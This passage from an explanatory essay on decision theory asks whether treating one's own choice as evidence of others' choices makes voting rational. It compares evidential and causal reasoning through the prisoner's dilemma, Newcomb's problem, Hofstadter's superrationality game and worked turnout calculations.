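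The two theories have been hard to separate by experiment. Colman, Pulford and Rose gave people five games with three options each, and most chose the option that was best for the pair if both took it. Krueger pointed out that someone who expects the other player to choose as they do would pick that option out of self-interest. Shafir and Tversky's results separate the theories better. Students who knew that the other player had cooperated could secure the best joint total, 150 points, by cooperating too, but they rarely did. Defenders of team reasoning could answer that learning the other's choice destroys the feeling of acting together, but they would then have to explain why news of a teammate's cooperation would have that effect.

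### Projection as an equilibrium

The economists Ali al-Nowaihi and Sanjit Dhami turned projection into a general theory of games in 2015. They gave each player a "social projection function", which maps each action the player might take to what the player expects others to do. This expectation changes with the player's own action if they reason evidentially, but not if they reason causally. In an evidential equilibrium, every player makes the best choice given their own function. The equilibrium is "consistent" if everyone's expectations are also correct.

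When all the functions are constant, a consistent evidential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means both players defect. If both players expect an exact match, they both cooperate (provided that 2R is at least T + S), and both expectations are correct. If one player expects a match and the other reasons causally, the first cooperates and the second defects. This is an evidential equilibrium but not a consistent one, because the cooperator's expectation was wrong.

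The theory makes the assumptions behind projection explicit, but it has drawbacks. If people expect an exact match, *p* is 1, which exceeds every threshold, so small changes in the payoffs usually make no difference. Other functions can make the predictions sensitive to payoffs again, but then the theory may fit almost anything. For example, al-Nowaihi and Dhami proved that in a game where two people split a cake by each naming a share, a suitable choice of functions can support any division.

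Berger tested the exact-match version on 434 students in Vienna, using a game designed to keep concern for others from affecting the result. Each student in a class chose a low or a high prize, and one student drawn at random from the smaller group won the prize that group had chosen. If everyone does as you do, choosing either prize for certain puts you in the majority and wins you nothing. The best plan is to choose at random but favor the low prize, so that the few who choose the high one can win it. The theory predicted that over three quarters would choose the low prize. Only 41% did when the prizes were 50 and 60 euros, and 25% when they were 20 and 100 euros. The theory also predicted that the wider gap would make the low prize slightly more popular, but it became less popular.

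This is strong evidence against the equilibrium theory as a general account of how people play games, but weaker evidence against projection in the prisoner's dilemma. As Berger notes, working out the best random plan is far harder than comparing "we both cooperate" with "we both defect", and people might manage that comparison without attempting the harder calculation.

Krueger's recent work treats projection more modestly. In *Heuristic Trust*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2025) list it as one of ten rules of thumb that people can use when deciding whether to trust a stranger. Their new survey of 224 people is about a different question, whether people would rather depend on someone who can give them money or someone who can take it away. But their main example, the trust game, shows how projection can help without conflicting with dominance. You have 100 dirhams and can keep them or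 hand them to a stranger, who will then either share the proceeds, leaving you with 250, or keep everything. Handing them over pays on average if the chance of sharing is above 40%. You can estimate that chance by asking what you would do in the stranger's place. By the 2/3 rule, someone who would share should put it at 67% and trust the stranger, while someone who would keep everything should put it at 33% and hold on to the money.

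## Is it rational to count one's own choice as evidence?

Acevedo and Krueger defended the voter who projects by comparing her to someone facing Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. In that problem, you can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. Before you choose, someone with a good record of predicting such choices has put $1 million in the opaque box if they expected you to take it alone, and nothing if they expected you to take both.

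Suppose the predictor is right with probability *R*, whichever you choose. The evidential rule compares these values:

value of taking one box = *R* × $1,000,000

value of taking both = (1 − *R*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

If the choice counts as evidence, taking only the opaque box has the higher expected value when *R* exceeds .5005. The causal rule recommends taking both boxes for any *R*, because the contents are already fixed and both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone.

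Acevedo and Krueger liken the voter who projects to the one-boxer in Newcomb's problem. The million corresponds to a strong turnout by her fellow supporters, and the $1,000 to the trouble she saves by staying home. Since philosophers disagree about which choice is rational there, Acevedo and Krueger conclude that the voter's illusion is "potentially rational", depending on the standard applied. This is fair but incomplete, because the one-boxer has the predictor's record as evidence that one-boxing is a good sign, while the voter has to find her own grounds for thinking that voting is.

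### Grafstein's theory of turnout

The political scientist Robert Grafstein had already built a theory of turnout on the evidential rule in 1991. Supporters of a party have a lot in common, so each one's decision to vote is correlated with higher turnout in the whole group, which is large enough to affect the result. According to Wikisum's *Grafstein*, another of the anonymous student summaries, most of his article is a formal proof that these premises lead to turnout like that in real elections.

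In Grafstein's analogy, you want to meet a colleague on his way to work. He has two possible routes and much the same tastes as you, so you should wait on the route you would take yourself. Dowding (2005), in *Is it Rational to Vote?*, agrees about where to wait but rejects the analogy. Your tastes help you guess where your colleague will walk, but you can't make him go for a walk by going for one yourself. Likewise, you can't make other people vote by voting yourself, so abstention still dominates unless your ballot is pivotal.

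The social theorist Jon Elster called it magical thinking to treat one's own choice as evidence of what others will do. Krueger answered that the voter claims no influence over anyone and only uses her choice to predict theirs. That is a good answer if magical thinking means a false belief about causes, but it doesn't answer Dowding, who can accept that the voter has no false beliefs and still ask why a better forecast is a reason to vote.

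*Newcomb's Paradox of Voting* describes a voter whose behavior is exceptionally informative about that of many other Americans. Most of them have already voted or decided not to. He can't make any of them vote, but he will have better news about their turnout if he votes himself.

Under functional decision theory, a newer rival to causal and evidential decision theory, you should choose as if you were also choosing for everyone who reasons as you do. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses this idea to defend the familiar retort to nonvoters that if everyone thought like that, nobody would vote. But this defense, too, works only if enough other voters reason as you do.

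### One vote in a toss-up election

Suppose two parties have 4 million supporters each, and the only question is how many of them will vote. Your information about each side is equivalent to having observed 1,000 of its supporters, 600 of whom voted. You treat your own choice as one more random draw from your own side and as no evidence about the other side.

If you vote, you should expect 601/1,001 of your side to turn out, and if you abstain, 600/1,001. The difference is 1/1,001, or about 4,000 votes.

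To see what this does to your side's chance of winning, start with how uncertain you are. The standard deviation of your estimate of each side's turnout is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,001), or about 1.55 percentage points. For the gap between the two sides it is √2 times as large, about 2.19 points. A normal curve with that spread has a height of 0.399/0.0219 = 18.2 at its center, where the parties are level. So:

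evidential change in the chance of winning ≈ 18.2 × 1/1,001 ≈ 1.8 percentage points

causal change in the chance of winning ≈ 18.2 × 1/4,000,000 ≈ 1 in 220,000

A one-dollar trip to the polls is worthwhile under the evidential rule if you value victory at more than about $55, but under the causal rule you would have to value it at more than $220,000.

The gap shrinks as you learn more about how many people on each side tend to vote:

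| Past observations of each side | Extra votes to expect if you vote | Rise in the chance of winning | Causal effect of your vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 1.8 points | 1 in 220,000 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 0.58 points | 1 in 70,000 |
| 100,000 | 40 | 0.18 points | 1 in 22,000 |

The causal effect grows because you still expect an even race and the observations have made you more certain of it. In a lopsided race, both effects are small. If you had 1,000 observations of each side but expected the other side's turnout to be 66%, voting would raise your side's chance by only 0.04 points, and the causal effect would be about 1 in 10 million.

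*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action*, a philosophical defense of evidential voting, considers the objection that polls and past results make one more vote insignificant as evidence. It replies that this information can also show that other voters are weighing the same things as you. Both points are right, because learning how many people vote makes your own choice less informative, but learning that they vote for your reasons can make it more informative.

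### Who is the voter a sample of?

The calculation's most doubtful assumption is that you are a random draw from your party. *'Rationality' of voting in elections* points out that voting may be irrational if few people vote for reasons like yours. If only one supporter in ten does, and your choice is no evidence about the rest, the 4,000 extra votes fall to 400 and the 1.8 points to about 0.18.

Your decision to vote may also be evidence that the other side will turn out. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* gives the example of a candidate whose plans for redistributive taxation draw both her supporters and her opponents to the polls. If your vote were equally strong evidence of turnout on both sides, these effects would cancel out, leaving only your vote's tiny causal effect. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but even partial cancellation would weaken the case for voting.

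Counting one's own choice as evidence can also be a reason not to vote. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, imagines a liberal voter who is both tolerant and conscientious, in a country where most conscientious people are conservative. She thinks her decision about whether to vote is a sign only of what other conscientious people will do. Her voting would then be evidence that her own candidate will do worse, so under the evidential rule she should stay home even if voting is no burden to her. Neal finds this reasoning bizarre, and it is hard to disagree. A defender of the evidential rule can accept the conclusion, but then can't defend the rule by its agreement with common sense about voting.

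Another difficulty is that you may already know your own motives. Philosophers call this the "tickle" defense, after a medical example. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion causes both cancer and an urge to smoke. If you notice the urge, you already have evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no more. Similarly, a supporter who feels keen to vote can infer from the feeling that others are keen too. If voting adds nothing to that inference, the 1.8 points disappear and only the 1 in 220,000 is left. The evidential and causal rules then lead to the same decision.

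In a passage on the prisoner's dilemma that Neal quotes, the philosopher Arif Ahmed replies that two people may share a way of deliberating as well as an inclination. You can know all your beliefs and desires and still not know what you will conclude from them until you decide. Your decision is then new evidence about anyone who deliberates the same way.

Ahmed's reply works best for someone who is undecided. A supporter who has never missed an election learns almost nothing from deciding to vote in this one. Wikisum raises the case of a supporter who would rather stay home but votes because doing so would be a good sign. It is unclear why she should expect other reluctant supporters to do the same. Grafstein himself wrote that people can act out of character and "foil the statistical dependence". Dowding adds that someone who votes for this reason makes herself less like the other supporters,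 unless they reason in the same strange way. Her vote is then mainly a sign of what people persuaded by the same argument will do, and there may not be many of them.

How much weight to give your choice is also partly subjective. If you counted it as ten observations instead of one, voting would raise your side's chance by about 18 percentage points, and if you counted it as a tenth of one, by about 0.18. Surveys can show that similar people tend to vote alike, but not how the others would have voted if you had made the opposite decision. After the election, you learn only what happened given the choice you made. Two supporters with the same information could therefore disagree about how much to project, and no election result would settle their disagreement.

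### Prisoners and twins

The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma *is* a Newcomb problem. To see this, suppose two prisoners receive money according to what they do. Each gets $1 million if the other stays silent, and each gets an extra $1,000 for informing on the other. The other prisoner's choice now does the work of the prediction: it decides whether you get the million, and you can't affect it. Informing corresponds to taking both boxes. By the evidential rule you should stay silent if the chance that your choices match is above .5005, the same threshold as before. (It is so much lower than the .71 for the usual payoffs because informing gains you so little.)

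Jordan Howard Sobel objected in a 1985 paper, *Not Every Prisoner's Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, and its title is surely right. If you think the other prisoner's choice is unrelated to yours, informing is also the right choice under the evidential rule, so the two rules agree. Lewis's argument works only if the players regard each other as similar.

José Luis Bermúdez objects that in a prisoner's dilemma, by definition, a player knows nothing about the other's choice, whereas in Newcomb's problem the choice and the prediction are linked. Neal dismisses this as a dispute about terminology, because it doesn't settle what the prisoners should do. He seems right, since two people can face the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and still have reason to think they are alike, whatever we call their situation.

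Neal's own doubt is more useful for thinking about voting. The predictor in Newcomb's problem examines you in particular, but the other prisoner's choice is no better a guide to yours than to the choice of anyone else of your type. Neal therefore compares both the prisoner's dilemma and voting to an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which your choice is evidence only about the population you belong to. In his example, each of two embezzlers can either leave in place a $1 million payment to the other or replace it with $1,000 for herself. Under the evidential rule, she should cooperate if what she knows about such people is equivalent to having seen fewer than about 1,000 of them, half of whom cooperated.

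One-boxers like to point out that they end up richer than two-boxers. Neal replies that if you pair embezzlers at random from a single population, the cooperators end up $1,000 *poorer* on average. They can look richer only when you combine different populations. Suppose, for example, that 80% of one group cooperates and 20% of another, that the groups are the same size, and that people meet only members of their own group:

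| | Average for cooperators | Average for defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Group where 80% cooperate | $800,000 | $801,000 |
| Group where 20% cooperate | $200,000 | $201,000 |
| Both groups together | $680,000 | $321,000 |

Cooperators do better overall because most of them belong to the generous group, but cooperating doesn't make anyone a member of that group. Similarly, voters may be on the winning side more often than abstainers because parties with keen supporters tend to win. But within each party, abstainers get the same result as voters without having to go to the polls. This is a strong reply to the argument that evidential voters must be doing something right because they do better.

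The twin prisoner's dilemma removes most of the doubts about whether the correlation is real. Your opponent is a copy of you in the same situation, so your choices will almost surely match. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, you can expect nearly 3 if you cooperate and only slightly more than 1 if you defect. The tickle defense is much weaker here, because the copy shares your motives and your deliberation, including any last-minute change of mind. Causal decision theorists still defect, because they can't affect the copy's choice and do better by defecting whatever it chooses. Finding that absurd is a reason to prefer the evidential rule, but it doesn't show that 4 million fellow supporters resemble copies of you.

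### Do people reason this way?

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called cooperation between people who expect to reason alike "superrationality". Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) describes a simplified version of the game Hofstadter ran with his friends. Each of 20 people can either add $2 to everyone else's payoff or add $5 to their own. If they all cooperate they get $38 each, and if they all defect they get $5 each. The evidential rule can recommend cooperating even when your choice is only weak evidence of the others' choices. It does so if each of the other 19 is 14 percentage points more likely to cooperate when you do, since 19 × $2 × 0.14 = $5.32, which is more than the $5 you give up by cooperating.

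Hofstadter hoped that most of his friends would cooperate, but 14 of the 20 defected. One of them, Scott Buresh, assumed that everyone was going through the same thoughts as he was. He felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he predicted that about a third of the others would cooperate. He then worked out that he would earn more by defecting, and defected. He projected onto the others but didn't treat his final choice as evidence, and Acevedo and Krueger's theory has to explain how people get from the first to the second. Some of those who cooperated had other motives. Charles Brenner said he didn't want to appear in an international journal as a defector.

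Oesterheld asks whether people reason superrationally in everyday life and leans toward thinking that they mostly don't. He takes Hofstadter's game as anecdotal evidence that they don't. As evidence that they do, he cites the drop in cooperation when players learn the other's choice, and a 2009 study by Fischer in which people who cooperated more also thought it more likely that their opponent would choose as they did. He also cites Krueger, DiDonato and Freestone's 2012 article on projection, but not Acevedo and Krueger's voting paper or Quattrone and Tversky's experiments. Voting comes up only in a remark by the philosopher John Leslie, who sees the beginnings of evidential reasoning in the thought "What if everybody in my party stayed in bed?"

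Oesterheld also doubts that such correlations matter much on Earth, even though he accepts superrationality. People usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices. They also tend to meet repeatedly, so they can reward cooperation and punish defection. And there are relatively few people on Earth, so even if your choice is a faint sign of what each of them will do, the faint signs don't add up to much. (His paper is about cooperating with the far larger number of beings who may live elsewhere in the universe.)

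Elections are an exception to some of this. Millions of people make the same decision on the same day, and a secret ballot makes it hard to reward or punish them. If evidential reasoning matters anywhere in ordinary life, it may well matter in a close election. But voters still have better evidence than their own choice, such as polls and past results.

### Voting for other people's benefit

A voter who cares about other people may have a reason to vote without counting their own choice as evidence. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a tiny chance of affecting an election can be a good reason to vote if the result matters to enough people. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan modeled this idea in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007). In a larger country, a vote is less likely to be pivotal, but the result affects more people. If the chance falls in proportion to the number of voters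 while the total benefit rises in proportion to the population, the two changes cancel out.

They write the benefit as

*B* = *B*<sub>self</sub> + α*N* × *B*<sub>soc</sub>

where *N* is the population, *B*<sub>soc</sub> is what you think victory would be worth to the average person, and α is how much you care about a stranger's gain compared with your own. In their example, a third of the population votes, and each candidate expects between 47% and 53% of the vote. With *n* voters, the chance of a pivotal vote is then about 1/(0.12*n*). If you think your candidate would benefit each citizen by $10, your vote is worth an expected $250 to the country, whatever its size. Someone who cares a tenth as much about strangers as about themselves should be willing to bear a cost of up to $25 to vote. A purely selfish voter who would gain $10,000 from victory can expect less than ten cents from voting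 in an electorate of a million.

Dowding rejects this solution because he thinks the chance of being pivotal is far too small. He cites an estimate of 1 in 10<sup>90</sup> for a US presidential election if each voter has a 49.9% chance of choosing one of the candidates. Edlin and colleagues put the chance at between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million, and note that over 500 congressional elections in the past century had margins of fewer than 1,000 votes. Their figure is much more believable because Dowding's assumes that you know every voter's leanings exactly, which nobody does before an election. Under that assumption, a tie is almost impossible unless the two sides are perfectly balanced.

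The argument is weaker where one side is sure to win. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* uses the example of New Jersey, where forecasters in 2020 gave the leading presidential candidate well over a 99% chance of winning. A vote there has almost no chance of changing the result, however much the voter cares about the country. It could still be evidence of how similar people in closer states will vote, so the evidential rule may recommend voting when the causal rule does not.

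Acevedo and Krueger objected to explaining turnout by concern for others and looked for egocentric sources instead. They complained that motives such as duty can't explain the patterns of turnout. That complaint doesn't apply to Edlin and colleagues' model, which relies on concern for others and predicts higher turnout when a race is close or the stakes are high. Like projection, the model fails to explain only one pattern, which is that supporters are easiest to mobilize when their candidate is slightly behind.
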